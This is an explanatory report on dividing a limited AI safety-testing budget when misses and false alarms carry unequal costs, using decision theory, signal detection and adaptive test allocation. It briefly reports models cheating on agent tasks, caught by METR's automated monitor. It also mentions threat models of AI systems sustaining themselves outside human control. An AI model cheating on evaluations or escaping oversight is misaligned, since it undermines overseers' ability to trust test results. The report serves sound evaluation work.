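# Dividing a limited budget among AI safety tests when missed dangers and false alarms have unequal costs

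## The decision that safety tests serve

An AI safety test checks whether an AI system could cause serious harm, for instance by helping a novice grow a virus or breaking into computer networks on its own. Developers test their models before release, and government institutes and independent evaluators also test some of them, mostly by agreement with the developer. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), every major AI laboratory now publishes safety evaluations before it deploys a new model, and regulators have begun to treat the results as their main evidence. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) notes that the EU AI Act mandates evaluations of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems), and that state laws in California and New York require public reporting of safety evaluations.

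Safety tests inform a decision about whether to deploy an AI system as planned or hold it, which means delaying it, restricting it or adding safeguards. Test results are often graded, hedged and partial, but the decision process needs clear-cut choices, as *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) points out. An evaluator who can afford only some of the tests has to ask which would most improve that choice. The answer depends on how bad the two possible mistakes are, and missing a real danger may be far worse than raising a false alarm. Decision theory and statistics offer three main ways to choose tests: minimise the average loss, guard against the worst case, or fix acceptable error rates in advance. These approaches can lead an evaluator to buy different tests with the same budget.

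### What the tests are and what they use up

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, separates tests of a model's outputs from tests of what people can do with the model. Almost all of these tests measure proxies. For example, to judge whether a model helps with a biological attack, evaluators might test whether it can supply a correct laboratory protocol.

The simplest kind of safety test is the question set, usually called a benchmark, in which the evaluator gives the model a fixed list of prompts and scores the answers. In expert red-teaming, which is less scripted, testers try to get around the model's safeguards by any means they can think of. This can uncover weaknesses that nobody had listed, but the outcome varies with the testers' skill, and two exercises are hard to compare.

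In an agent-task test, the evaluator gives the model tools and a goal and lets it work through many steps. METR, an independent evaluator, ran such a test on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. It gave the model 170 software tasks, each with an estimate of how long a skilled human would need. METR then fitted a curve of success rate against human time and estimated that the model would have a 50% chance of succeeding at a task that takes a skilled human 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

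Human-uplift trials, which compare people who have access to a model with people who do not, are the slowest kind of safety test. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading language models. Participants then attempted the steps of a workflow for producing a virus. Of those with the models, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those without, a difference that chance could easily explain. The trial took eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions. At the average attendance, that is about 22,600 hours of participants' time, not counting the staff, the laboratory or the months of preparation.

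The cost of a test ranges over several orders of magnitude. *Risky-Bench* (2026), a safety test for agents that help with everyday tasks, reports computing costs of $50 to $500 per agent for about 1,000 task attempts, though its listed prices and token counts imply about $1,050 for the most expensive agent. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the cost of running nine models through nine agent benchmarks once at about $40,000, for 21,730 runs. Repeating this for a total of eight passes, which the article considers necessary for statistical credibility, would cost roughly $320,000. These benchmarks measure general capability, but agent tests for dangerous capabilities work in much the same way, so their costs should scale similarly.

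Evaluators also cannot easily cut costs by running only a sample of each test. Hugging Face reports that researchers have reduced the computing needed for question sets a hundredfold or more while keeping nearly the same ranking of models, but that the best reduction for agent tasks is about two to three and a half times. Preserving a ranking is easier than finding a rare dangerous behaviour, so safety testers should expect smaller savings than these.

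Some inputs are expensive for reasons unrelated to computing. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) quotes the head of a testing company whose client wanted a harder cybersecurity benchmark built on unpublished software vulnerabilities. A single vulnerability can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and governments also bid for them. Uplift trials become more expensive as AI becomes more useful, because it costs more to have people work without it, according to METR's February post on its studies of programmers (2026).

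Calendar time is often the tightest limit. Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a model before release instead of weeks, often through one rate-limited connection shared with other testers. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen collected the disclosed testing windows with an AI model's help and spot-checked them, so the entries are tentative. By that list, the UK AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, while under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most such evaluations. METR's test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max took two weeks. Eight days after first getting access, METR learned that a bug might have affected the version under test and that it should ideally rerun the evaluations. An eight-week laboratory trial does not fit into any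 of these windows, even if the evaluator has the money for it.

Even an evaluator with plenty of money and time could not run every possible test, because there are too many combinations of actors and hazards. In CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from a Washington policy institute, Carter Musheno recommends measuring separately what novices, experts, organisations and states can accomplish with and without a model. Testing all four for several hazards, with enough repetitions to trust the results, is already a large programme, and evaluators would have to repeat it after each material change to the model. Musheno adds that no set of pre-release tests can cover every scenario. In practice evaluators omit some tests and, at their best, list what they omitted. METR confined its November 2025 assessment to two threats, the automation of AI research and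 models that sustain themselves outside human control. It did not assess the model's alignment, its potential for misuse, its persuasive abilities or its knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

### Two ways to be wrong

Suppose the evaluator holds back a system when the tests indicate danger and deploys it otherwise. There are then four possible outcomes, where "safe" means acceptably safe.

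| | Deploy | Hold |
|---|---|---|
| **System is dangerous** | Miss (false negative) | Correct hold |
| **System is safe** | Correct deployment | False alarm (false positive) |

A miss happens when the tests indicate no danger in a dangerous system, and a false alarm happens when they indicate danger in a safe one. The miss rate is the probability of a miss given a dangerous system, and the false-alarm rate is the probability of a false alarm given a safe one. The false-alarm rate is easy to confuse with the share of alarms that are false, but the two can differ greatly.

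In a small example, METR used an automated monitor to look for cheating by models on agent tasks. On a collection of known cheating by other models, the monitor missed 5%. On 385 new runs it flagged 27, and METR's staff checked these by hand and judged 14 to be real cheating. The other 13, nearly half of the alarms, were false. There were roughly 370 honest runs, so the false-alarm rate was only about 3.5%. Cheating was so rare that even this low rate produced almost as many false alarms as real ones.

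The decision therefore depends partly on the prior, the probability of danger that the evaluator assigns before running the test. A test result changes that probability according to its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the system is dangerous divided by its probability if the system is safe. A ratio above 1 is evidence of danger, a ratio below 1 is evidence of safety, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves the prior unchanged. This applies both to alarms and to clean results, in which the evaluator observes no dangerous behaviour. For example, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max took no harmful action in any of METR's 30 runs on three scenarios designed to tempt a model into harmful action. How reassuring that is depends on how likely a dangerous model would be to behave well in all 30 runs.

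Statisticians call the two errors type I and type II, but which one is the miss depends on the null hypothesis, the claim that stands until the data overturn it. A type I error is the rejection of a true null. Hong and colleagues ran a superiority trial, in which the null is in effect that the models give no uplift, so a type I error is a false alarm. A regulator who presumes a system dangerous until the developer proves otherwise has the opposite null, so for that regulator a type I error is a miss. Two evaluators could both limit their type I error rate to 5% and be guarding against opposite mistakes. This report therefore uses "miss" and "false alarm", which keep their meaning under either null.

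The same trial shows that even a careful study can have a high miss rate. A trial's power is the probability that it detects a real effect, so the miss rate is one minus the power. Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power, but far fewer participants than expected finished the work, with or without a model. They later calculated that if the models had doubled the odds of completing the core sequence, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. For an evaluator who regards a doubling as dangerous, that is a miss rate of about 64%. For a tripling of the odds, which is close to the effect they had planned around, the miss rate is 27%. Their further analyses narrowed the range of plausible effects and pointed to a modest benefit, but on its own, the main finding of no significant difference is weak evidence of safety.

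### Three choices, and an example with one test

The evaluator's problem contains three separate choices: which tests to run, how much to spend on each, and what result triggers a hold.

The choice of tests determines which dangers the evaluator can detect. Spending more on a cybersecurity test, for example, does not reduce the miss rate for biological weapons dangers.

Spending more on a chosen test buys more repetitions, participants or computing, usually with diminishing returns. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) per task attempt, METR's largest allowance to that date, and saw only a modest benefit beyond 5 million. Repetition can matter more. Hugging Face cites a customer-service benchmark on which performance can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when measured as consistency over eight runs, a drop that one run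 would not reveal.

Evaluators can change the trigger for a hold without spending more, and they can easily overlook that they have chosen one. For a given test, a stricter trigger, one that holds systems on weaker signs of danger, lowers the miss rate and raises the false-alarm rate. More spending on a well-designed test can lower both rates, so it makes little sense to judge a budget without knowing the trigger. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) warns that evaluations with very conservative settings risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily. The trigger may also depend on judgements made within the test. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the measurement depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating, so a hold rule based on that measurement would have depended on the same judgements.

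It also matters which error rate a test is designed to reduce. *AILuminate* (2025), a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, gives each system a single grade meant to support yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to release it. The benchmark is designed to minimise the "false-safe rate", which is how often its automatic grader passes a response that violates the rules. Even if that rate is low, the benchmark could miss dangerous systems much more often if its prompts don't cover what makes them dangerous.

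A small example has one system, one test and two possible decisions: deploy the system or hold it. Deploying a safe system loses nothing, while deploying a dangerous one loses 101 units. Holding either kind loses 1 unit because of delay and extra safeguards. The left side of the table shows these losses, and the right side shows the regrets. The regret of a choice is its loss minus the loss from the choice that would have been best had the truth been known.

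| | Loss: deploy | Loss: hold | Regret: deploy | Regret: hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **System is safe** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **System is dangerous** | 101 | 1 | 100 | 0 |

The two halves differ only in the row for a dangerous system. Even the right decision, holding the system, loses 1 there, and regret leaves out that unavoidable loss. The cost of a miss is the additional loss from deploying a dangerous system instead of holding it, which is 101 minus 1, or 100. The cost of a false alarm is the additional loss from holding a safe system, which is 1. The loss ratio, L, is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm, so L = 100 in this example. This figure is an assumption chosen for round numbers. Real error costs are disputed, partly because different people bear them.

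The test misses 5% of dangerous systems and flags 10% of safe ones. A flag is therefore 0.95 / 0.10 = 9.5 times as probable from a dangerous system as from a safe one. A clean result is 18 times as probable from a safe system as from a dangerous one (a likelihood ratio of 0.05 / 0.90, or 1/18). The evaluator can always deploy the system, always hold it, or hold it only if the test flags it. The value of a test is how much the chosen criterion improves when the decision can depend on the result, so the test has no value under the first two policies. The table leaves out the price of the test, which an evaluator would have to express in the table's units before buying it. It also leaves out the prior probability that a system is dangerous, which an evaluator needs to minimise expected loss but not to guard against the worst case.

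## Minimising expected loss

An evaluator who minimises expected loss assigns a probability to each possible state of the world, uses those probabilities to weight each option's average loss, and chooses the option with the smallest average. Statisticians usually call this the Bayesian approach. Under this approach, the value of a safety test is the amount it reduces expected loss by changing decisions. A test has no value if the evaluator would make the same decision after every possible result, however much it reveals about the system.

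### What a test is worth before anyone runs it

The standard method for valuing a test before running it comes from business statistics. *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 1961) separates choosing an action once the results are in (terminal analysis) from choosing which experiment to run (preposterior analysis). In preposterior analysis, the evaluator works out the best decision after each possible result and the expected loss from that decision. The average of these losses, weighted by the probability of each result, is the expected loss with the test. Subtracting this from the expected loss of deciding now gives the expected value of sample information, and the test is worth buying only if it costs less than that.

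According to the lecture notes *Sequential Decisions*, a related basic theorem of expected utility theory is that waiting for an experiment's result is strictly better if the experiment costs nothing and might change the decision. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of information as how much a signal could reduce expected loss if the decision-maker used it optimally. A safety test is therefore worth less than this calculated value to a developer who would deploy a flagged system anyway because a competitor is about to release one. Medicine has used the same theory for some time, and Ades (2004) noted growing interest in applying it to decide whether a treatment needs further research.

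Evaluators have to make up the probabilities and costs, which is an obvious objection to this method. Raiffa and Schlaifer replied that any decision under uncertainty relies on such judgements, and that people who leave them unstated end up following convention. They complained that statisticians treated conventional thresholds such as 5% and 95% with "superstitious awe". They thought a decision-maker first picks out a few reasonable contenders by intuition, and should use formal analysis only where it seems likely to be worth the effort. An evaluator with fifty candidate tests would therefore calculate values only for a shortlist.

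Minimising expected loss also suits testers who run out of time or money. The evaluator usually needs only the number of successes and failures, regardless of whether the tester stopped at a planned number of runs or when the money ran out. Methods that fix error rates in advance depend much more on the plan for when to stop.

### From the loss ratio to a rule for deploying

Let *q* be the probability that the system is dangerous once the test result is in. Deploying risks the cost of a miss with probability *q*, and holding risks the cost of a false alarm with probability 1 − *q*. Deploying is at least as good as holding when

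*q* × (cost of a miss) ≤ (1 − *q*) × (cost of a false alarm).

Dividing both sides by (1 − *q*) and by the cost of a miss gives

*q* / (1 − *q*) ≤ 1/L.

The left side is the posterior odds of danger, so the evaluator should deploy if those odds are at most 1/L. With L = 100, the odds must be at most 1 to 100, which is a probability of 1/101, or just under 1%.

The posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the result. A clean result therefore justifies deployment only if its likelihood ratio is at most

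1 / (L × prior odds).

The likelihood ratio of a clean result is the miss rate divided by one minus the false-alarm rate. With a prior of 5%, the prior odds are 1 to 19 and this ratio can be at most 0.19, so a clean result must be at least 5.3 times as probable from a safe system as from a dangerous one. It must be at least 43 times as probable with a prior of 30%, and 100 times with a prior of 50%. A test that flags 10% of safe systems can therefore miss at most about 17% of dangerous systems with a prior of 5%, 2.1% with a prior of 30% and 0.9% with a prior of 50%.

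Hong and colleagues' trial of novices in a virus laboratory shows how demanding this is. The trial had about a 64% chance of missing a doubling of the odds of success. If its false-alarm rate was the conventional 5%, a finding of no significant difference has a likelihood ratio of about 0.67. At L = 100, such a finding could justify deployment only if the prior was below about 1.5%, and below 1% the evaluator would deploy without the trial. If the result is read only as significant or not significant, even this expensive trial could have led to a system's release only when the prior was between about 1% and 1.5%. The methods that fix error rates in advance address how many clean runs would meet the 1/L rule.

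### The one-test example solved

In the example, the test misses 5% of dangerous systems and flags 10% of safe ones, and L = 100. The figures below leave out the 1 unit lost on every dangerous system, even one that is held.

Suppose the prior is 5%. Without a test, always deploying has an expected loss of 0.05 × 100 = 5 units and always holding has one of 0.95 × 1 = 0.95. The evaluator should hold. With the test, preposterior analysis considers two results:

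- **A flag** has probability 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.1425. It raises the probability of danger to one third, so the evaluator holds, and the expected loss is the two-thirds chance that the system was safe, or 0.667.
- **A clean result** has probability 0.8575. It lowers the probability of danger to about 0.29%, which is under the limit of 1/101, so the evaluator deploys, with an expected loss of about 0.29.

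The weighted average is 0.345. The test cuts the expected loss from 0.95 to 0.345 and is worth 0.605 units. If holding a safe system costs $1 million, the evaluator should pay up to $605,000 for this test. (With the unavoidable unit included, the expected loss falls from 1 to 0.395, and the saving is the same.)

The next table repeats the calculation for other priors.

| Prior | Best choice without the test | Expected loss of that choice | Expected loss of following the test | Value of the test |
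|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | Deploy | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.5% | Deploy | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| 1% | Hold | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| 5% | Hold | 0.95 | 0.345 | 0.605 |
| 10% | Hold | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| 15% | Hold | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.02 |
| 30% | Hold | 0.70 | 1.57 | 0 |

The test can change the decision only for priors between about 0.1% and 15%. Below that range, even a flag leaves the odds of danger under 1 to 100, so the evaluator deploys regardless. Above it, even a clean result leaves the odds too high to deploy. At a prior of 30%, the test has no value, because an evaluator who followed its result would lose more than twice as much as one who held the system without testing.

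The test is worth most at a prior of about 1%, where the evaluator is nearly indifferent between deploying and holding. Even there it is worth less than one unit, the loss from a single false alarm. No test of a single system can be worth more than one unit, however bad a miss would be, because the evaluator can always hold the system instead of testing it. The severity of a miss therefore can't justify a very large testing budget unless holding also causes a large loss or the results will inform many decisions.

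Whether an evaluator gains more from reducing misses or false alarms depends on both the prior and the loss ratio L, which is 100 here. Cutting the miss rate by one percentage point lowers expected loss by 0.01 × prior × 100, and cutting the false-alarm rate by one point lowers it by 0.01 × (1 − prior). At a prior of 5%, these reductions are 0.05 and 0.0095, so reducing misses helps about five times as much. At a prior of 0.5%, they are 0.005 and 0.00995, so reducing false alarms helps about twice as much, even though a miss causes 100 times the loss of a false alarm. So few systems are dangerous at that prior that most of the test's errors are false alarms. In general, the ratio of the first reduction to the second is L times the prior odds. This ratio equals 1 at the prior where an evaluator without the test would switch from deploying to holding. An evaluator who would deploy without the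 test therefore gains more from reducing false alarms, and one who would hold gains more from reducing misses.

The same method shows how many times to run a single test. Suppose the prior is 5% and errors are independent between runs. With two runs, the best policy is to hold the system if either run flags it, and the expected loss falls from 0.345 to 0.193. With three, the best policy is to hold if at least two flag it, and the loss falls to 0.063. A fourth run saves only another 0.01. If each run costs 0.1 units, the evaluator should plan on three. These savings depend largely on the errors being independent. If a second run had the same blind spot as the first and always gave the same result, it would not reduce the expected loss.

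Severity, L, and the prior odds enter the rule only as a product, so doubling either has the same effect. Tafveez (2026), in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, found that four AI models do not behave this way when they decide whether to look at safety evidence. Each model played a professional about to deploy a system and could first pay to inspect a report on it. A successful deployment earned 100 points, a failure lost 150 and cancelling earned nothing. If every reported problem would have caused a failure, inspection was worth 150 points times the probability of a problem, which is 15 points at 10% and 105 points at 70%. A model that minimised expected loss would therefore pay 30 points to inspect at the higher probability but not at the lower one. Raising the stated probability from 10% to 70% increased the inspection rate by at most 21 percentage points, while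 raising the severity from negligible to high increased one model's rate, that of o3, from 15% to 89%. The models still explained their choices mostly in terms of expected value. An evaluator who lets a model decide which checks to run should therefore not take such an explanation as proof that the model weighed the probabilities properly.

### When a fixed answer beats testing

Most tests produce a score, and the evaluator chooses which score triggers a hold. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of decisions made from noisy signals, shows where to set that threshold. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) applies the theory to AI regulation. Under the weak precautionary principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible damage. Under the weak innovation principle,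 regulators should fully count what society loses when they block something harmless. Kaivanto argues that both principles follow from minimising expected loss, and that they apply at opposite ends of the same scale.

In the simplest version of the model, the scores of safe and dangerous systems form two bell curves of equal width, with the curve for dangerous systems centred at a higher score. The distance between the two centres, measured in standard deviations, is the test's discriminability, written *d*′. When *d*′ is zero, the test is no better than a coin toss. The best trigger is the score whose likelihood ratio equals 1 / (L × prior odds), the same quantity as in the rule for deploying. As L or the prior odds rise, the best trigger falls, and the evaluator holds more systems on weaker signs of danger.

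The one-test example fits this model with a *d*′ of about 2.93. The trigger behind its 5% and 10% error rates is too lenient for a prior of 5%. At the best trigger, the test misses 2.1% of dangerous systems and flags 19% of safe ones, and the expected loss falls from 0.345 to 0.28 without extra spending. At a prior of 30%, a still stricter trigger would flag 43% of safe systems, miss only 0.3% of dangerous ones and cut the expected loss from 0.70 to 0.39. The test is therefore worthless at that prior only if it reports nothing more than "flagged" or "clean". An evaluator should ask for the underlying scores before deciding that a test is worthless.

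The results differ when the test is weak. The next table keeps the prior at 5% and L at 100, with each test set to its best trigger.

| Discriminability (*d*′) | Safe systems held | Dangerous systems missed | Saving compared with always holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.9% | 0.02% | 0.0001 |
| 1 | 88% | 1.5% | 0.04 |
| 2 | 43% | 3.4% | 0.37 |
| 2.93 | 19% | 2.1% | 0.67 |

With the weakest test, the best trigger is so low that the evaluator holds almost every system whatever its score. The test reduces expected loss by only a ten-thousandth of a unit, so at practically any price the evaluator does better to hold the system without testing it.

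Kaivanto calls such cases corner solutions. When the expected cost of misses far exceeds that of false alarms, the regulator should block the technology without waiting for further experiments, as the precautionary principle demands. When the expected cost of false alarms is far higher, the regulator should allow the technology without waiting. In between, the best policy is to wait and monitor. Finite costs never produce an exact corner solution, because a sufficiently extreme score could still change the decision. Kaivanto therefore counts a case as a corner solution when the chance of such a score is below a tolerance that the regulator sets. For people who treat some harm as infinitely bad, the corner solution is exact, and no test result could change their decision.

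Even a good test can become less useful as the costs become more unequal. At a prior of 5%, raising L from 100 to 10,000 reduces the saving from the best test in the table from 0.67 to 0.16. For the original pass-or-flag test, the range of priors in which it can change the decision moves down to between about 0.001% and 0.18%. Advocates of extreme caution sometimes call for more testing while describing the harm as almost unlimited. Under this criterion, harm that large weakens the case for testing unless the prior is very low or the tests are very good.

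Kaivanto points out that a serious risk does not by itself put a case in the corner, because the probabilities, the cost of a false alarm and the quality of the test also matter. Harm caused by a hold, such as leaving hospitals with worse software while a model is delayed, raises the cost of a false alarm and reduces the advantage of a correct hold, so L falls. Regulators can also lower L with a regulatory sandbox, where a company tries out a product for a limited time with a limited number of users. A miss then does less damage, and test results can again make a difference. A staged release of a model should have the same effect.

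Distrust of the tests can also produce corner solutions. Someone who thinks that current AI safety science cannot tell dangerous systems from safe ones in effect sets *d*′ to zero. The decision then depends entirely on whether L times the prior odds is above or below 1, and small disagreements about costs lead one group to demand a ban and another to demand no restrictions. Kaivanto also sees a limit to the approach for general-purpose models, because their uses are so open-ended that nobody can list all the possible errors and their costs, which are needed to calculate L.

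### Choosing the next run from the results so far

A full preposterior analysis of a large test suite is rarely practical, because the number of possible sequences of results grows too fast. Evaluators can instead use a simpler rule to choose each run based on the earlier ones. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) tried this in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* on 70 airline customer-service scenarios, such as rebooking a flight or cancelling a reservation. The agent and the simulated customer were both versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each scenario has a fixed impact score: 5 if the task involves an irreversible action, 4 if it changes a record and involves a payment or confirmation, 3 for other changes and 1 for looking something up.

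The method is a form of Thompson sampling, a way of dividing trials between options whose success rates are unknown. It works as follows:

1. The program runs one scenario chosen at random and records whether the agent failed.
2. It fits a statistical model to all the results so far. From features known in advance, such as whether the task involves a payment, the model predicts a failure probability for every scenario, including those not yet run.
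3. For each scenario it forms a probability distribution over the true failure rate. The prediction counts as much as two trials, and the scenario's own failures and successes count one each.
4. It draws one random value from each distribution and multiplies it by the scenario's impact score.
5. It runs the scenario with the highest product, records the result and returns to step 2 until the budget is spent.

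The random draw keeps the program from settling too early. A scenario with few trials has a wide distribution, so it sometimes produces a high value and is tested again. As clean results accumulate, the distribution narrows around a low rate and the scenario becomes unlikely to be chosen. For example, a scenario with an impact of 5 and a predicted failure rate of 50% has an average product of 2.5 before any trials. After four clean trials, if the prediction stays the same, the average is 1.25. That is still higher than the maximum for a look-up task, which has an impact of 1 and would reach a product of 1 only if it failed every time.

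Maji and Ghose Chowdhury compared the methods by replaying 824 recorded trials, between 6 and 17 per scenario. Whenever a method picked a scenario, they gave it the next recorded result. They repeated this for 30 random orderings. With a budget of 50 trials, the adaptive method found 86% of the impact-weighted failures that a perfectly informed evaluator could have found with the same budget, while even allocation found 25%. Even allocation used about a third of its trials on the 24 scenarios with no recorded failures, compared with under 3% for the adaptive method.

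A cruder method achieved much of this gain. It usually ran the scenario with the highest impact times observed failure rate, otherwise picked one at random, and reached 82% with 50 trials. The full method did clearly better only at budgets of 300 to 500 trials. At 700 trials, all the adaptive methods found nearly everything, while dividing trials evenly found 81%. An evaluator with a small budget could therefore get most of the benefit from a spreadsheet of impact scores and a running count of failures.

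The 86% is a share of what was possible in 50 trials, and corresponds to only about a fifth of the impact-weighted failures in all the recordings. The published cost figures also imply that roughly four trials in ten ended in failure under even allocation, so the program had many failures to learn from within its first few runs. In a test for dangerous behaviour that appears once in a thousand runs, 50 trials would usually produce no failures, and the allocation would depend almost entirely on the impact scores, which the researchers set by a fixed rule. If the rule scored a danger too low, the method would give it fewer runs. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn that a scenario with few trials is unexamined and should not count as verified safe, and they note that their results come from a single airline environment.

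This method differs from minimising expected loss mainly in its objective, which adds up impact over every failing trial. The tenth failure of the same payment task therefore counts as much as the first. But the first few failures may be enough to decide whether to deploy, and after that, more of them don't affect the decision. An evaluator making that decision would move on to a scenario whose result could still change it. Finding many failures is more useful to a developer who wants to fix them.

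### Splitting money between cheap and reliable graders

Evaluators also have to pay for grading. An automated grader may cost a fraction of a cent per answer, while a human expert costs far more but is far more reliable. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) shows how to divide a budget between two such graders when the aim is to estimate an average, such as the share of a model's answers that are harmful.

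One scheme uses a cheap grader to score every answer and a reliable grader to score a random sample of them as well. The evaluator corrects the cheap grader's average score by the average difference between the two graders on the sample, giving more weight to answers that were less likely to be selected. This removes the cheap grader's bias, so the estimate is right on average however poor that grader is, although a poor one makes the estimate noisier.

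When every answer has the same chance of going to the reliable grader, the best chance is

√[ (cheap cost / reliable cost) × E / (V − E) ],

where V is the variance of the reliable scores and E is the average squared difference between the two graders. For yes-or-no grades, E is simply the share of answers on which the graders disagree. If E is nearly as large as V or larger, the formula no longer applies, and the evaluator should drop the cheap grader and spend everything on the reliable one.

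Suppose 20% of answers are harmful, so that V = 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, the graders disagree on 4% of answers, and the reliable grader costs 100 times as much as the other. The formula gives √(0.01 × 0.04 / 0.12), or about 5.8%, so the reliable grader grades roughly one answer in seventeen but still accounts for about 85% of the spending. This achieves the same precision as reliable grading alone at about a third of the cost.

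Now suppose that only 1% of answers are harmful, which is closer to the rate in many safety tests. V falls to about 0.01. A cheap grader that disagrees with the reliable one on 4% of answers now makes more errors than there are harmful answers, and it is useless under the formula. Automated grading saves the most money when the behaviour is common, but evaluators find common dangers easily anyway.

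The evaluator can do better by sending answers to the reliable grader when the cheap one is likely to be wrong. The best probability of sending an answer is proportional to the square root of the cheap grader's expected squared error on that kind of answer, and the most doubtful answers are always sent. For example, nearly half of the 27 flags from METR's cheating monitor were false, while the monitor probably missed about one real case among the 358 runs it passed. If a human check costs 100 times as much as the monitor, then under this formula the evaluator should check every flagged run, as METR did, and about 7% of the others (some 25 runs). The extra checks would show whether the monitor's miss rate is as low on the new model as on the older cheating that METR used to measure it.

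In practice, an evaluator does not know V or the cheap grader's errors and has to estimate them. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested two ways of doing this. In one experiment, they estimated how often people would prefer GPT-4's answers to Claude 2.1's. A small language model was the cheap grader, and ten judgements by a larger model stood in for the reliable grader. When they took the settings from earlier comparisons of other models, they needed only about 40% of the usual budget for the same precision. The improvement was smaller when they had no such data and learned the settings from the first 200 answers. The second case is more realistic for safety tests because a new kind of danger has no earlier comparisons to use.

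The scheme minimises the error of an estimated average, but the evaluator's loss depends on whether that average falls on the right side of the trigger. If the trigger is a harmful-answer rate of 1% and the first few hundred grades already put the rate near 10%, more precision from any grader cannot change the decision. The money would do more good on a test whose result is still close to its trigger. An evaluator could use the formula to get the most precision per dollar and preposterior analysis to decide when to stop paying for more.

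## Guarding against the worst case

For a new kind of danger, an evaluator may have no credible prior from which to calculate expected loss. Two other criteria need only a list of the possible states of the world and the loss from each choice in each state. Under minimax loss, the evaluator chooses the option with the smallest worst-case loss, and under minimax regret, the option with the smallest worst-case regret. The two are easy to confuse because both concern the worst case, but in the one-test example, an evaluator who follows minimax loss never buys the test, while one who follows minimax regret may buy it. Dominitz and Manski (2025) discuss both criteria alongside expected loss in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* and point out that decision theory does not rank any of the three above the others.

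### Minimax loss

The statistician Abraham Wald studied minimax loss in a 1950 book. The minimax rule chooses the policy with the smallest worst-case average loss. In the one-test example, holding loses 1 unit whether the system is safe or dangerous, and deploying a dangerous system loses 101. If the evaluator deploys dangerous systems with probability *p*, the average loss when the system is dangerous is 1 + 100*p*, which is above 1 unless *p* is zero. The test misses 5% of dangerous systems, so deploying after every clean result has a worst-case average loss of 1 + 100 × 0.05 = 6. An evaluator following the minimax rule should therefore always hold, so the test has no value under this rule.

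A more accurate test would not bring the worst loss below 1, because holding a dangerous system loses 1 unit even though it is the correct decision. If the test missed one dangerous system in a million, deploying after a clean result would have a worst loss of 1.0001. With a perfect test, the worst loss would be 1.

The argument for this rule is precaution. An evaluator who always holds loses 1 unit whatever the truth is, and nobody has to defend a made-up probability. That guarantee is most valuable when someone is trying to bring about the bad state. Attackers look for a safeguard's one weakness, so its average strength is a poor predictor of how it will perform against them. The weak precautionary principle, which Kaivanto derives from expected loss, is milder, because under expected loss a high enough cost of false alarms can still justify deployment.

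Minimax loss ignores that cost. Suppose holding a system loses 1,000 units whether it is safe or dangerous, deploying a dangerous system loses 1,100, and deploying a safe one loses nothing. A miss would then cost 100 and a false alarm 1,000, so L would be only 0.1. An evaluator minimising its worst-case loss would still hold every system. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Capital Budgeting*, reject the worst-case approach to company investment for a similar reason. A headquarters that maximised its worst-case profit would never invest, because any project might produce nothing.

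Minimax loss also depends on losses that no decision can change. If holding a dangerous system lost 0 and deploying it lost 100, deploying would still be 100 worse than holding. The table of losses would then be identical to the table of regrets, so the evaluator would deploy a few systems and be willing to pay for the test. In this example, the two worst-case criteria disagree only because every decision about a dangerous system loses at least one unit.

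### Minimax regret

Leonard Savage reviewed Wald's book in 1951. He criticised its pessimism and suggested comparing choices by regret instead of loss. In the example, the regret is 1 for holding back a safe system and 100 for deploying a dangerous one.

Suppose the evaluator has no test and deploys with probability *p*. The average regret is 1 − *p* if the system is safe and 100*p* if it is dangerous. Raising *p* lowers one and raises the other, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

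1 − *p* = 100*p*, which gives *p* = 1/101.

The largest regret is then 100/101, or about 0.990, slightly less than the 1 unit from always holding.

With the test, the evaluator always holds after a flag and deploys with probability *a* after a clean result. A safe system gives a clean result 90% of the time and a dangerous one 5% of the time, so the regrets are 1 − 0.9*a* and 100 × 0.05 × *a* = 5*a*. They are equal when

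*a* = 1/5.9, or about 0.17.

The largest regret falls to 5/5.9, or about 0.847, so the test is worth 0.990 − 0.847 = 0.143 units. If holding a safe system costs $1 million, the evaluator should pay up to $143,000. An evaluator who minimised expected loss with a prior of 5% would pay up to $605,000 for the same test.

This answer is attractive because evaluators who disagree about the prior can still agree on it, provided they accept the same costs. But agreeing on it can mean accepting a much higher expected regret. Because the regrets in the two states are equal, the expected regret is 0.847 whatever the prior. An evaluator who believes the prior is 5% could reduce it to 0.345, about half a unit less, by always deploying after a clean result.

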